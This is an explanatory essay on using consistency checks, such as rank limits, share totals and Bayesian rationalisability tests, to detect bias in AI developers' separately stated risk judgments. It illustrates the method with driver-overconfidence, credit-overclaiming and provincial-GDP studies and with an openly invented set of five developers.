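# Checking separately given AI risk judgments against each other for bias

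## What does it mean to check a set of answers instead of each answer?

A consistency check tests whether all the judgments in a set could be right at once. The person running it does not need to know the correct answers. If all thirty pupils in a class say they are taller than the class median, at least fifteen are wrong, and a visitor can know this without measuring anyone. Such checks are used in psychology, forecasting, medicine, banking and accident statistics. They may also be useful for artificial intelligence. Developers, the companies that build AI models and publish statements about their risk, mostly judge their own systems, and nobody can check any one of these judgments against a known truth.

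Take five fictional developers, A to E. An outside body puts two questions to each of them about its own model. Is it safer than the median developer's model? And how probable is it that the model will cause a stated catastrophe, say an attack that kills more than 10,000 people, within the next year? All five say that their model is safer than the median, and all five put the risk at 1%. (The answers, like every number about A to E, are invented.)

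No one can refute any of these answers on its own. A may have the safest model of the five. A year without the catastrophe has a probability of 99% if the risk is 1% and 95% if the risk is 5%, so it fits both answers almost equally well. Even the catastrophe would not prove A wrong, because events with a probability of 1% sometimes happen.

The five answers cannot all be true together. Only two of the five models can be safer than the median model, so at least three developers are wrong about their rank. If all five 1% figures are right, the models are equally dangerous, the median risk is also 1%, and no model is below it. A's claims about its own risk and rank can both be true only if the median risk is higher than 1%, which means that at least three of the other four models carry more risk than their developers admit. The same is true of B, C, D and E. The 1% figures are consistent with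 each other and conflict only when combined with the claims about rank.

The test can find inconsistencies because the outside body asked each developer only about its own model. This is separate elicitation, where "elicitation" is the forecasters' word for drawing a judgment out of someone. If the outside body had asked A to rank all five models, A would have had to put some of them in the bottom half. Its ranking could have been badly slanted and still have been a possible ranking. Separate answers don't have to be consistent with each other, so they can break an aggregate constraint, a condition that the whole set must meet if every answer in it is right. Here the constraint is that no more than two of the five models can be safer than the median.

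*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the idea a general form. A tester asks a model several questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation to each other, then checks whether the model's answers do too. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, though the rule alone is not enough to tell which. The paper applies this to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. Turning or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who is winning. Yet across 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, shifted by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%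 of them. Even a chess novice can therefore catch mistakes in the engine's evaluations, which is encouraging for outsiders who know much less about a model than its developer does.

### Five kinds of constraint

| Constraint | What must hold if every answer is right | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | No more than half of a group can be better than its median. | In an office of eleven people, at most five can be faster typists than the median. |
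| Totals | Shares of one whole add up to 100%. | Two flatmates cannot do 70% and 60% of the cleaning. |
| Mutual comparisons | If one side is ahead in a comparison, the other is behind. | Two brothers cannot each be the taller one. |
| Several judgments of one object | Where there is one right answer, people who give different answers cannot all have it. | One doctor finds a fracture on an X-ray and another finds none. |
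| Logically linked probabilities | An event cannot be more likely than something it implies. | Rain on Saturday cannot be likelier than rain at some point in the weekend. |

From a failed check we can work out the minimum total error, but not which answers are wrong. The flatmates' claims add up to 30 percentage points too much, but one flatmate may account for the whole excess.

The check in each row also depends on an assumption. Ranks and mutual comparisons need a common scale, and totals need agreement on what the whole contains. Comparing several judgments of one object requires a single right answer, and there may not always be one. In a University of Chicago podcast about the book *Noise*, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, the host recalls a 1981 study in which 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical criminal cases. They agreed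 unanimously on a prison term in only three. If each case has one proper sentence, many of the judges must have missed it, but this doesn't follow if several sentences can be equally proper.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, worked out the logic of checking a set of answers for language models that grade other language models' output. If two graders disagree about which answers a third model got right, they cannot both be fully correct, though the disagreement does not reveal who erred. Agreement rules out nothing, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, because the graders may share the same mistake. Even if a set passes the check, every answer in it may be wrong.

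### Probability, bias and noise

The last two rows are harder to apply when the answers are probabilities. A probability judgment is how strongly someone expects an event, on a scale from 0 (it will not happen) to 100% (it certainly will), and it depends on what that person knows. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain this with two tosses of a fair coin. Someone who has seen neither toss should give two heads a probability of 25%, since that is one of four equally likely results. She should raise the probability to 50% if she learns that the first toss came up heads, or lower it to 0 if it came up tails. Changing a probability to fit new evidence is called updating.

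If the coin lands heads and then tails, a person who saw only the first toss would say the chance of two heads is 50%, and a person who saw only the second would say 0%. Both have reasoned correctly. So two different probabilities for the same event, unlike two opposite verdicts on a fracture, do not by themselves prove that anyone made a mistake.

Bias is error in a consistent direction. A forecaster who wrongly thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads will put the chance of two heads at 36% instead of 25%, and will overrate it every time. Noise is error with no consistent direction. Satopää and colleagues imagine a forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first of the two, and so puts the chance of two heads at either 0% or 50%. His forecasts are right on average, but each one is too high or too low by chance. In Sunstein's examples, a bathroom scale that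 reads five pounds too heavy every morning is biased, while marksmen whose shots land all over the target are noisy.

Satopää and colleagues write that it is difficult, "arguably impossible", to tell bias from noise in a forecast of one event. Their method separates the two by comparing forecasts of many events with what then happened. No such record exists for forecasts of an AI catastrophe. If A's true risk were 3%, its answer of 1% might come from a habit of judging itself too favorably or from a random error that could as easily have made the answer too high. Answers from several developers give an observer a little more evidence, because noise should push some of them up and others down.

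### Why a set can fail

Suppose the outside body runs the rank check on A to E and the set fails. Most people will attribute the failure to bias. Each developer may favour its own model, whether from commercial interest or because it knows its own safety work best and thinks of it first.

But developers also have different private information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that some of their internal systems are more capable than anything the public can use, which widens the gap between what developers and outsiders can examine. Each of the five might have found and fixed a serious flaw in its own model without hearing of similar fixes elsewhere. Each would then have some reason to place itself ahead. At least three would still be wrong, even though none was biased. Theorems about medians set exact limits on how much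 of this pattern unbiased reasoning can produce in a group.

Different definitions can make a failure disappear. If A uses "safer" to mean that its model gives less help with biological weapons, and B uses it to mean that its model discriminates less, both can be right, because they are ranking different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a dozen developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Amazon's covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. NVIDIA's included unlawful discrimination at scale, and xAI's set its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. The frameworks also typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk, so in practice an observer won't find anything as tidy as a set of five plain percentages.

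A small set of answers can also fail by chance. Suppose the five developers have no idea where they rank and each answers as if tossing a coin. Half of the time, three or more will say "safer", and the set will fail even though nobody is biased. Four or more will say it 19% of the time, and all five 3% of the time. With fifty developers, four-fifths or more would say "safer" by chance only about once in 84,000 tries. Unanimity among five is therefore fair evidence of something other than chance, but a bare majority of three is hardly evidence at all. Whatever the reason three developers say "safer", at least one of them is wrong.

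In real data, a set check can fail for several reasons at once. *Why Do Men Report More Opposite-Sex Sexual Partners Than Women?* (Mitchell, Mercer and colleagues, 2018) examines a check that fails in every survey of its kind. In a closed population, men and women should report the same average number of opposite-sex partners, because every such pair adds one to each side's total. In a large British survey, men reported an average of 14.14 lifetime partners and women 7.12. Capping the most extreme answers reduced the gap from 7.02 to 5.47, so a few very high answers accounted for more than a fifth of it. Adjusting for whether people counted their partners or estimated reduced it further. The researchers also looked at who ends up in the sample and at social norms that may lead people to misreport. The mismatch showed that something was wrong with the answers or the sample, but the researchers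 needed separate analyses to find out how much each cause contributed.

### Why AI risk invites such checks

The usual way to test a risk estimate is to compare it with events, as insurers can do with flood models and flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, points out that this is impossible for AI catastrophes because the events have not occurred, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the estimates. Developers release new models every few months, but in the invented case, about 73 years would have to pass without a catastrophe before that record was twenty times as probable under a yearly risk of 1% as under one of 5%.

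As a partial substitute, Jackson and colleagues suggest measures of internal quality, such as whether a risk model ranks its variables in the same order when different experts supply the inputs. They note that such stability does not guarantee accuracy. Their measures apply to one risk model at a time. Comparing answers from several developers applies a similar idea to a group of judges, with the same caveat.

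The judges also have a stake in the answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a "structural conflict of interest" in which a developer competes on capability and speed while deciding whether its own system is too risky to release, and its safety staff may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve a model early. It proposes independent auditors with access to confidential information, who could also compare developers directly. Checking a set of answers is much weaker than an audit, but it requires only the answers and doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

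A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't prove it. Because it affects all developers in much the same way, comparing their answers can reveal some shared biases but not others. If developers all rank themselves ahead of their rivals, their rankings will contradict each other, because they can't all be ahead. But if they all give figures that are too low, the comparison won't reveal it, since five answers of 1% agree with each other even when the true risk is 10%.

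## Can most developers rationally believe they are safer than the median?

Psychologists have concluded that people rank themselves too high, mostly from surveys in which more than half place themselves in the top half. In the best-known of these surveys, Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked groups of drivers in Sweden and the United States to rank themselves among the people in the room on a ten-step scale. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves above the median for safety and 93% for skill, compared with 77% and 69% of the Swedish drivers. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with the other drivers in their state. On Svenson's scale, 93% put themselves above the median for safety and 91%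 for skill.

Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that better-than-average answers alone cannot show overconfidence. Many psychologists take such answers as proof of overplacement, which means ranking oneself higher among others than the evidence supports. Some of Svenson's drivers must have been wrong about their rank, but a false belief can come from sound reasoning. A traveller who leaves her umbrella at home because the forecast gave a 10% chance of rain has not reasoned badly if it rains. Benoît and Dubra argue that the drivers may also have reasoned soundly.

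### How 60% of drivers can rightly rate themselves above average

Their example, which they first gave in *Overconfidence?* (2007), has a large population with three equally common types of driver. In any one period, a low-skilled driver causes an accident with probability 4/5, a medium-skilled driver with probability 2/5, and a high-skilled driver never. The drivers know these figures but not their own type, so at the start each gives herself one chance in three of being each type. Then everyone drives for one period. For 150 drivers, the average result looks like this:

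| Skill | Drivers | Chance of an accident | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 4/5 | 40 | 10 |
| Medium | 50 | 2/5 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 150 | 2/5 | 60 | 90 |

A driver who had no accident can update with Bayes' rule. She multiplies the starting probability of each type by the probability that a driver of that type would have had no accident, then divides each product by the sum of all three. High skill gets 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, medium skill 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5, and low skill 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. The sum is 3/5, so her updated probabilities are 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9. The last column of the table gives the same answer, since 50 of the 90 drivers without an accident are highly skilled.

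The median driver has medium skill, so each of the 90 is more likely than not to be better than the median. Her expected chance of an accident has fallen to 2/9, compared with 2/5 for the whole population. These drivers make up 60% of the total, and all of them are justified in rating themselves above average. Forty of them are no better than the median, but they have no way of knowing it.

The other 60 drivers know that they are not highly skilled. If we add up everyone's probability of being highly skilled, we get 90 × 5/9 + 60 × 0 = 50, which is the number of highly skilled drivers. Some drivers' probabilities are too high and others' are too low, but these errors cancel out in the sum.

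The drivers in the example start from a common prior, which is the belief about the group that all judges share before each sees private evidence about herself. A set of answers is rationalisable if unbiased judges could have given it by updating a common prior on private evidence. Benoît and Dubra prove that a set of answers is rationalisable whenever fewer than 100% of the judges claim to be above the median. Very large shares arise when the evidence is an easy test, because passing is slightly good news for many people and failing is very bad news for a few.

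For AI developers, a year without a catastrophe is an easy test of this kind. Suppose that half of all models have a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe and the other half have a 5% risk (invented numbers). On average, 97% of models would get through the year without one, and each of their developers could say without bias that its model was probably in the safer half. But each could be only 51% sure, because the riskier models also had a 95% chance of getting through the year.

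### Three tests that use confidence as well as rank

Nearly everyone can rationally be 51% sure of being in the top half, but fewer can be 70% or 90% sure. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives three theorems, each of which supplies a test. In all three, y is the size of the top group (50% for the top half). Two also use q, a confidence level higher than y, and x, the share of judges who are at least q sure of being in the top group.

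The simplest test, which we can call the share test, applies when a share x of people are each at least q sure of being in the top y of the group. Their answers are rationalisable if and only if qx ≤ y. Suppose 80 of 100 people are at least 70% sure of being in the top half. If their confidence is justified, about 56 or more of them must be there. The top half has only 50 places, so their answers are not rationalisable. At most 50/70 of the group, or 71.4%, could rationally be that sure.

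The hit-rate test compares the same beliefs with the true ranking. It replaces y with the share of all judges who both hold the belief and are in the top group, and qx must not exceed that share. For example, at least 70% of the people who are at least 70% sure must be right. This test is stricter because the people who are both confident and right can't outnumber the places in the top group. It is the only one of the three tests that requires knowing the true ranking.

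In the averaging test, every judge gives a probability of being in the top group, and the average of these probabilities must equal y. In the driver example, the average probability of being in the top third is 50/150, or one third, so the answers pass. Any set of answers that passes this test also passes the share test. The averaging test can reveal modesty as well as conceit, but it works only if the unconfident judges answer too.

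The share test changes how we read Svenson's survey. His drivers marked a place on a scale and gave no probabilities, so we have to guess what they meant. Benoît and Dubra consider the case in which each driver marked the median of the ranks she thought possible, so she saw at least an even chance of ranking that high. With q at 50%, the share of drivers who rationally place themselves in a top group can be at most twice the size of that group. Among the Swedes, 65.7% put their safety in the top 40%, which is under the limit of 80%, and their other answers pass too. The American answers fail, since 46% put their skill in the top 20%, where the limit is 40%. The excess is 6 percentage points, not the 26 we would get by comparing 46% with 20%.

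The safety answers that Koppel and colleagues collected on Svenson's scale also fail this rule, since 46.5% of people placed themselves in the top 20%. The skill answers are within the limit, with 34.5% placing themselves there. Such failures are limited evidence of bias because nobody paid these people for accuracy, and the online volunteers may drive more safely than the other drivers in their state.

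### What the experiments found

Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments with easy quizzes of math and logic puzzles, and paid people according to how well they judged their own rank. In one, 129 people saw sample questions and then chose between betting on their own score and betting on the color of a chip drawn from a bag. Either bet paid $10 if it won.

When people could bet either on finishing in the top half of previous test-takers or on a draw from the bag with a 50% chance of winning, 74% bet on themselves. In a survey, this would have looked like the usual better-than-average effect. When the bag offered a 60% chance instead, 64.3% still bet on themselves, well below the 83.3% that the share test allows. When the bet was on finishing in the top 30% and the bag offered a 50% chance, 51.9% bet on themselves, which is also below the limit of 60%, so no result failed the share test.

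The hit-rate test showed evidence of bias. At least half of the people who bet on placing in the top 30% should have placed there, but only 32.8% did. Even under the assumptions most favorable to them, unbiased people would do this badly less than 1% of the time. Of those who chose to bet on placing in the top half rather than take a 60% chance of winning, 54.9% placed there. That is below the expected 60%, but the gap could easily be chance.

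In the other experiment, 74 students stated the probability that they would finish in the top half. A computer then drew a probability at random. Students who had stated a higher probability than the computer's won $10 if they finished in the top half, and the rest won $10 with the probability the computer drew. Under this rule, students who wanted to win as much money as possible should have stated what they believed. The average answer was 67.2%. It should have been 50%, or just under 52% if students rounded up to the even numbers they could choose from.

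These answers failed the averaging test but passed the share test at all nineteen confidence levels the researchers checked. For instance, 35% of the students were at least 80% sure of placing in the top half, which is below the share test's limit of 62.5%. Yet only 58% of these confident students finished there, so the share test can miss a good deal of overplacement. Nobody can run the hit-rate test on AI catastrophes, because the true ranking of the models is unknown. The averaging test is therefore the most useful of the three for developers, provided that they all give a number.

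The errors were also unevenly spread. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves, on average, a 71% chance of making the top half, and 71% of them did. Those with three or four correct answers gave themselves about a 70% chance, but only about 40% of them made it.

Other groups have found similar results. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, gave 1,063 trainee truck drivers reasoning and numeracy tests, and paid them $2 for correctly naming which fifth of their group they scored in. If the trainees were unbiased, those who named the middle fifth should have come from it more often than from any other fifth. But on the numeracy test, 40% of trainees in the lowest fifth named the middle fifth, compared with 18% of those who were actually in it. The researchers estimated a 0.5% chance that unbiased trainees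 would produce a misfit this large on the reasoning test, and a 0.1% chance on the numeracy test. Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True overconfidence*, asked people how likely they thought they were to hold each possible rank, and again found more overplacement than rational updating could explain.

Benoît and colleagues cite two proper tests that did not find overconfidence, one by Clark and Friesen and the other in *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008). Moore and Healy found that people mistakenly rank themselves above others on easy tasks and below others on difficult ones. They suggest this happens because people don't know how hard a task is for everyone else. Someone who does well on an easy quiz partly credits her own ability, when most people did well.

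Benoît and Dubra show that the reversal can appear even when everyone knows how hard the test is. If 80% of people fail a test, and more skilled people are slightly more likely to pass, then 80% have reason to think they are a little below average. Similarly, if AI developers' main evidence came from an attack that broke the safeguards of four models in five, most unbiased developers would put themselves in the less safe half.

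People also may not believe the answers they give. In the experiment with the 74 students, overstating one's chances by 30 percentage points cost less than 54 cents on average, so a student who liked betting on herself could do so for little money. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief elicitation when more than money matters*, removed this attraction by letting people choose between bets on themselves in two different tasks. The average stated chance of a top-half place was then only 54%. They conclude that at least 68% of what the usual method would count as overconfidence is deliberate overstatement. The results for the trainee drivers also suggest deliberate overstatement. Burks and colleagues found that 55% of the more socially dominant trainees claimed a place in the top fifth on the reasoning test, against 33% of the less dominant ones, although 20% of each group belonged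 there.

A developer that describes its own model in public has much more than 54 cents to gain from a flattering answer. If a set of such answers fails a test, some developers may have overstated what they believe, so the failure doesn't show that they have deceived themselves.

### What five confident developers would prove

Suppose the five fictional developers, A to E, each say they are at least 70% sure that their model is safer than the median. To apply the share test, we first treat their models as five independent draws from a large population whose spread of risk everyone knows, and take "the median" to be that population's median. This simplifies the calculation, but it is an idealisation, because the real field is small and nobody knows its spread of risk.

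According to the share test, at most y/q of an unbiased population can be at least q sure of being in the top y. A developer picked at random from that population therefore has at most a y/q chance of being that sure. For five developers picked independently, the chance that all of them are that sure is at most (y/q)⁵. For example, the chance that all five are at least 70% sure of being in the top 50% is at most (0.5/0.7)⁵, or 18.6%.

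| Each developer is at least this sure of beating the median | Largest unbiased share of a population | Largest chance that all five say so |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| 60% | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| 70% | 71.4% | 18.6% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 55.6% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 3.1% |

A result that luck would produce almost one time in five is poor evidence of bias. Many researchers reject an explanation only if it would produce the data less than 5% of the time. Five developers would meet that threshold only if each were about 91% sure, but nine would just meet it if each were 70% sure, since luck would produce that result 4.8% of the time.

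If the developers are unbiased, the chance of seeing such answers is at most 18.6%. This is not the chance that they are unbiased, which also depends on how likely bias seemed beforehand. Unbiased developers reach the 18.6% maximum only with a particular kind of evidence, such as an internal safety test that every model in the safer half passes and 43% of the others also pass. If the developers' tests are known to be much more lenient than that, passing them can't justify 70% confidence.

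The calculation also assumes that the outside body counted every developer it asked. If it had asked eight and only the five most confident had replied, the result would not show bias, because at least five of eight unbiased developers could be 70% sure up to 83% of the time. The five must also have separate evidence. If they all relied on one outside evaluator and none of them knew how strict it was, a lenient evaluator would make them all confident, and the true ceiling could be far above 18.6%.

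### Ranking the five against each other

The original question to A to E was about the median of the five, and for that question we can't multiply the chances. Only two of the five models can be safer than the median model, so if A's is one of them, only one place is left for the other four. The true ranks are therefore not independent, even if each developer tests its own model separately.

Two rivals can each believe they are probably the better one without either being biased. Benoît and Dubra show this in response to the economist Colin Camerer, whom they quote as writing that under a common prior two firms cannot each think they are more likely to be the more skilled. Suppose one of two firms is better, neither knows which, and each privately takes a test that the better firm always passes and the worse one passes half the time. A firm that passes should be 2/3 sure that it is the better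 one, and half of the time both firms pass. With an easier test, which the better firm passes 99% of the time and the worse one 98%, both pass 97% of the time, but each is then only 50.3% sure.

We can invent a similar case for the five developers, with made-up numbers. Suppose an evaluator is lenient with probability 2/7 and passes all five models, and is otherwise strict and passes only the two safest. It tells each developer only its own result. A developer passes with probability 2/7 + 5/7 × 2/5 = 4/7. It is among the two safest with probability 2/5, and then it always passes. So a developer that has passed should be 2/5 ÷ 4/7 = 70% sure of being safer than the median of the five. All five pass whenever the evaluator is lenient, so 28.6% of the time all five should be 70% sure of this.

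This is more than the 18.6% we found for independent developers, and it is the highest chance that any kind of evidence can produce when the five are ranked against each other. The maximum falls to zero if each developer is completely certain, because they can't all be right when only two of the five can be safer than the median. If the five are instead drawn independently from a large population, they can all be certain and all be right.

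### Averages and different meanings of "safe"

All of these limits apply to the median. If developers say their models are "safer than average" and mean the arithmetic mean, most of them can be right. Suppose four of the five models carry a yearly risk of 1% and the fifth carries 10% (again invented). The mean is 2.8%, so four of the five are safer than the mean. Similarly, a few drivers have most of the road accidents. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* gives examples of accident data in which about 70% to 90% of drivers are safer than the mean.

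The same distinction applies to what a developer believes about its own model. Suppose A is 90% sure that its model's yearly risk is 0.5%, but sees a 10% chance that a hidden flaw has raised it to 20%. If the median risk is 1%, A can truthfully say it is 90% sure of being safer than the median. But its overall estimate of its own risk should be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%, more than twice the median. The possible flaw barely affects A's answer to a question about rank, but it greatly raises A's answer to a question about absolute risk, the total probability of the harm.

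If judges rank themselves by such overall estimates, even very lopsided ranks may be rational. Benoît and Dubra prove that 99% of a population can rationally expect their own skill, averaged over everything they think possible, to be higher than the skill of 99% of the population. We should therefore ask judges for the probability that they are in the top half, because a bare claim to be "safer" could rest on either way of averaging, and we would not know which limit to apply.

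Developers who mean different things by "safe" may all be right that they are safer than the median, and their definitions may reflect real disagreement about which dangers matter. Benoît and Dubra cite Van den Steen and Santos-Pinto and Sobel, who suggest that people invest in different skills because they disagree about which ones matter. Similarly, a developer will probably work most on the danger it considers the main one, and then judge all models by how well they avoid it, a test on which its own model is likely to do well.

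In that case the tests apply to each measure separately, but not to the set as a whole. If all five developers say how sure they are that their model is safer than the median on biological weapons, there is only one ranking again, so the tests apply. A precise question may also reduce the better-than-average effect. Benoît and Dubra quote Moore as writing that such effects are weakest for attributes that are specific, public and objectively measurable.

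### When the developers can read each other's answers

Svenson's drivers did not know how the others had answered, but developers publish their statements, so in principle each can learn from what the others say. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule must give an event the same probability if their probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and have not shared it.

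Suppose both firms with the private test have passed it. Each is then reasonably 2/3 sure of being the better firm, and each announces this. Their estimates conflict, since one gives the first firm a 2/3 chance of being better and the other gives it 1/3. But a firm that had failed would have known for certain that it was the worse one, so each announcement reveals that the firm making it passed. Both firms now know that both passed, which favors neither of them, so both should move to 1/2.

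For the five developers, the effect depends on the comparison group. If they are independent draws from a large population that everyone understands, A's claim to be safer than the median and B's claim are about different events. A learns nothing about its own model from B's answer, and all five can read each other's statements and remain 70% sure. In reality, nobody understands the population that well. If A learns that four other developers are just as confident after similar internal tests, it should suspect that such tests are easier to pass than it had thought, and become less sure of its own rank.

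Publication matters much more if the developers are ranked against each other. In the example of the sometimes lenient evaluator, the announcements show all five developers that everyone passed. The evaluator must therefore have been lenient, so passing is no evidence of which models are safest, and each developer should lower its probability of being in the top two from 70% to 40%, because two of the five models are in the top two. More generally, once their probabilities are common knowledge, unbiased developers with a common prior must agree on each model's chance of being in the top two. These chances must add up to 200%, because there are two places. Five public claims of 70% add up to 350%, so if the developers repeat them after reading each other's answers, at least one of the theorem's conditions does not hold.

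Bias is one of several possible reasons. The developers may have started with different priors. One may have been convinced that its training method makes models safer, while another was convinced of the opposite. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether rational people can differ in this way before seeing any evidence. The developers may also not believe each other. A developer that regards its rivals' safety claims as marketing learns little from them and has some reason to stick to its 70%, but outsiders can then discount its own claim in the same way.

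## Do the separate answers add up to the known total?

Unlike a set of ranks, which is either possible or impossible, a set of shares can miss its total by a measurable amount. John Lennon claimed to have written about 70% of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", and Paul McCartney put his own part in the song at 80%. Schroeder (2017) points out in *Who's Really Doing the Work?* that these claims add up to 150%, which is 50 points too much. Most Beatles scholars think Lennon was the one exaggerating, but they could not have learned that from the sum.

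How strong this check is depends on where the total comes from. Shares of a song must add up to 100% by arithmetic. A country's output has to be measured, and somebody may measure it badly. The total for accidents is a count of events, and people may disagree about which events to include.

### Shares that must make 100%

In their classic study, *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples about 20 household activities. Each spouse, answering alone, marked a point on a line to show how responsibility for each activity was divided between husband and wife. In 27 of the couples, the shares the two spouses claimed for themselves added up to more than the whole. Random memory errors could explain this in one couple, but they should cancel out over many couples.

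The average excess was small; Schroeder gives the spouses' combined claims as 103%. The spouses also claimed too much responsibility for starting arguments and messing up the house, which is hard to explain as vanity. Ross and Sicoly argued that people overclaim because they remember their own actions more easily than their partner's.

If that is right, over-claiming should grow with group size, because each member has more of other people's work to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley tested this prediction in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016). In their cleanest experiment, they randomly assigned 339 Chicago museum visitors to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as possible in a minute, then estimated what percentage of the team's squeezes they had made. On average, the claims added up to 104% in teams of three and nearly 114%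 in teams of six.

A larger team's total can exceed 100% by more even when each person is no more biased, because it includes more people's errors. If everyone claimed two percentage points too much, a team of three would total 106% and a team of six 112%. In the museum, the average excess per person was about 1.3 points in the small teams and 2.3 in the large ones, so individual errors grew, but by less than the totals suggest.

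Half of the teams had to estimate every other member's share before their own. This reduced over-claiming, while in the large teams that were not asked to do this, members' claimed shares added up to 122.8%. People who have just written down five other percentages may lower their own to make the total 100%. To rule this out, the researchers asked some members of MBA study groups only to list the other members' names, without assigning them percentages. Over-claiming fell there too. Without the list, claims in groups of eight or more added up to over 140%.

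The series also produced much larger totals, but on weaker evidence. One total, almost 236%, comes from an online survey in which 1,962 people each recalled a group they had once belonged to. The survey asked only one member of each group, so the total is extrapolated from that member's claim. People may also more readily recall groups in which they did a lot of the work.

Schroeder told Medical Xpress (2016) that people were surprised by the extent of over-claiming and believed their own reports were accurate. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, by contrast, found deliberate overstatement in bets on test results. Adding up the answers can't separate sincere overstatement from deliberate overstatement, because an answer of 70% adds the same amount whether or not the person believes it.

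### Nations, states and an invented country

The excess is much larger when people judge their own country. *We Made History* (Zaromb et al., 2018) asked students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their country had contributed. The average answers ranged from 11% in Switzerland to 61% in Russia, and the 35 averages added up to 1,156%, even though most of the world's countries were not included.

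The blog post *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* disputes the researchers' reading of this as national narcissism. The question was deliberately vague, and the students may not have understood it as asking for a share of a fixed whole. Someone who answers 60% might mean that the country's contribution was fairly large, just as one might rate a film six out of ten, and such ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. The students also had no option to say they did not know.

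A survey of nearly 4,000 Americans removed part of this doubt by telling people that there are 50 states and that their contributions to US history should total 100%. The average answers from each state's residents still added up to 907%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Americans Exaggerate Their Home State's Role in Building the Nation*. Half of the sample took a quiz on the breadth of American history before answering, but the quiz made no difference.

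The survey also asked people about states they did not live in. Virginians credited Virginia with 41% of the nation's history, while other Americans credited it with 24%, still a large share for one of fifty states. So even people who weren't judging their own state gave Virginia more than half the share that Virginians did.

Even an imaginary place can produce an excess. Warren (2020), in *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?*, describes experiments by Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues about Oloram, a fictitious country, and its territory Adivigan. They told 302 people that Oloram had 5, 20 or 50 territories and that all the contributions to its history should total 100%, then asked for Adivigan's share:

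| Territories in Oloram | Equal share | Average answer for Adivigan | Sum if every territory got this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 23% | 115% |
| 20 | 5% | 16% | 320% |
| 50 | 2% | 12% | 600% |

Nobody has a stake in Adivigan. The researchers explain the error by saying that people who are asked about one territory treat the rest as a single group and give that group too little of the total. In another experiment with five territories, people who rated only one gave it 39%, while those who rated all five gave each exactly 20%. More detail made the error worse. When Adivigan was one of 20 territories, people who read a detailed description of its banks and trees gave it 36%, while those who had only its name gave it 14%.

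So a total above 100% doesn't by itself show that developers are biased in their own favor. A developer asked separately about its own share is in the same position as a person rating one territory, and it knows far more about its own system than about anyone else's. If A to E were each asked what share of the industry's progress they had made, and their answers came to 195%, the excess would be no larger than the one that strangers produced for Adivigan. To attribute any of it to self-interest, the outside body would need a comparison, such as outsiders' answers to the same question about one developer at a time.

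### Chinese provinces and the national figure

For decades, each Chinese province calculated its own gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produced in a year, while the National Bureau of Statistics calculated the country's. The provinces' figures should have added up to roughly the national one. In 2012 they added up to 5.76 trillion yuan, or 11%, more than the national total of 51.93 trillion, according to China Daily's *Discrepancies in GDP figures raise concern* (2014).

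Local officials had a motive to inflate their numbers, because growth helped them win promotion. But the provinces' sum can be too high even if every office is honest. Suppose a steel company has its head office in one province and a mill in another, and the mill adds 10 billion yuan of value in a year. The first province counts the 10 billion because the company keeps its accounts there, and the second counts it because the steel is made there. Both rules are defensible, but using both makes the sum 10 billion yuan too high. Zhang Liqun, a researcher at a government think tank, gave this kind of double counting as a main cause of the gap. An official of the national planning agency added that provinces, unlike countries, have no customs posts to record what crosses their borders.

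Yang Yongshan, a former chief statistician of Shaanxi province's statistics office, objected that there could be no innocent explanation for a gap in the same direction every year. This is a good argument against random error but a weak one against double counting, which always pushes the sum up.

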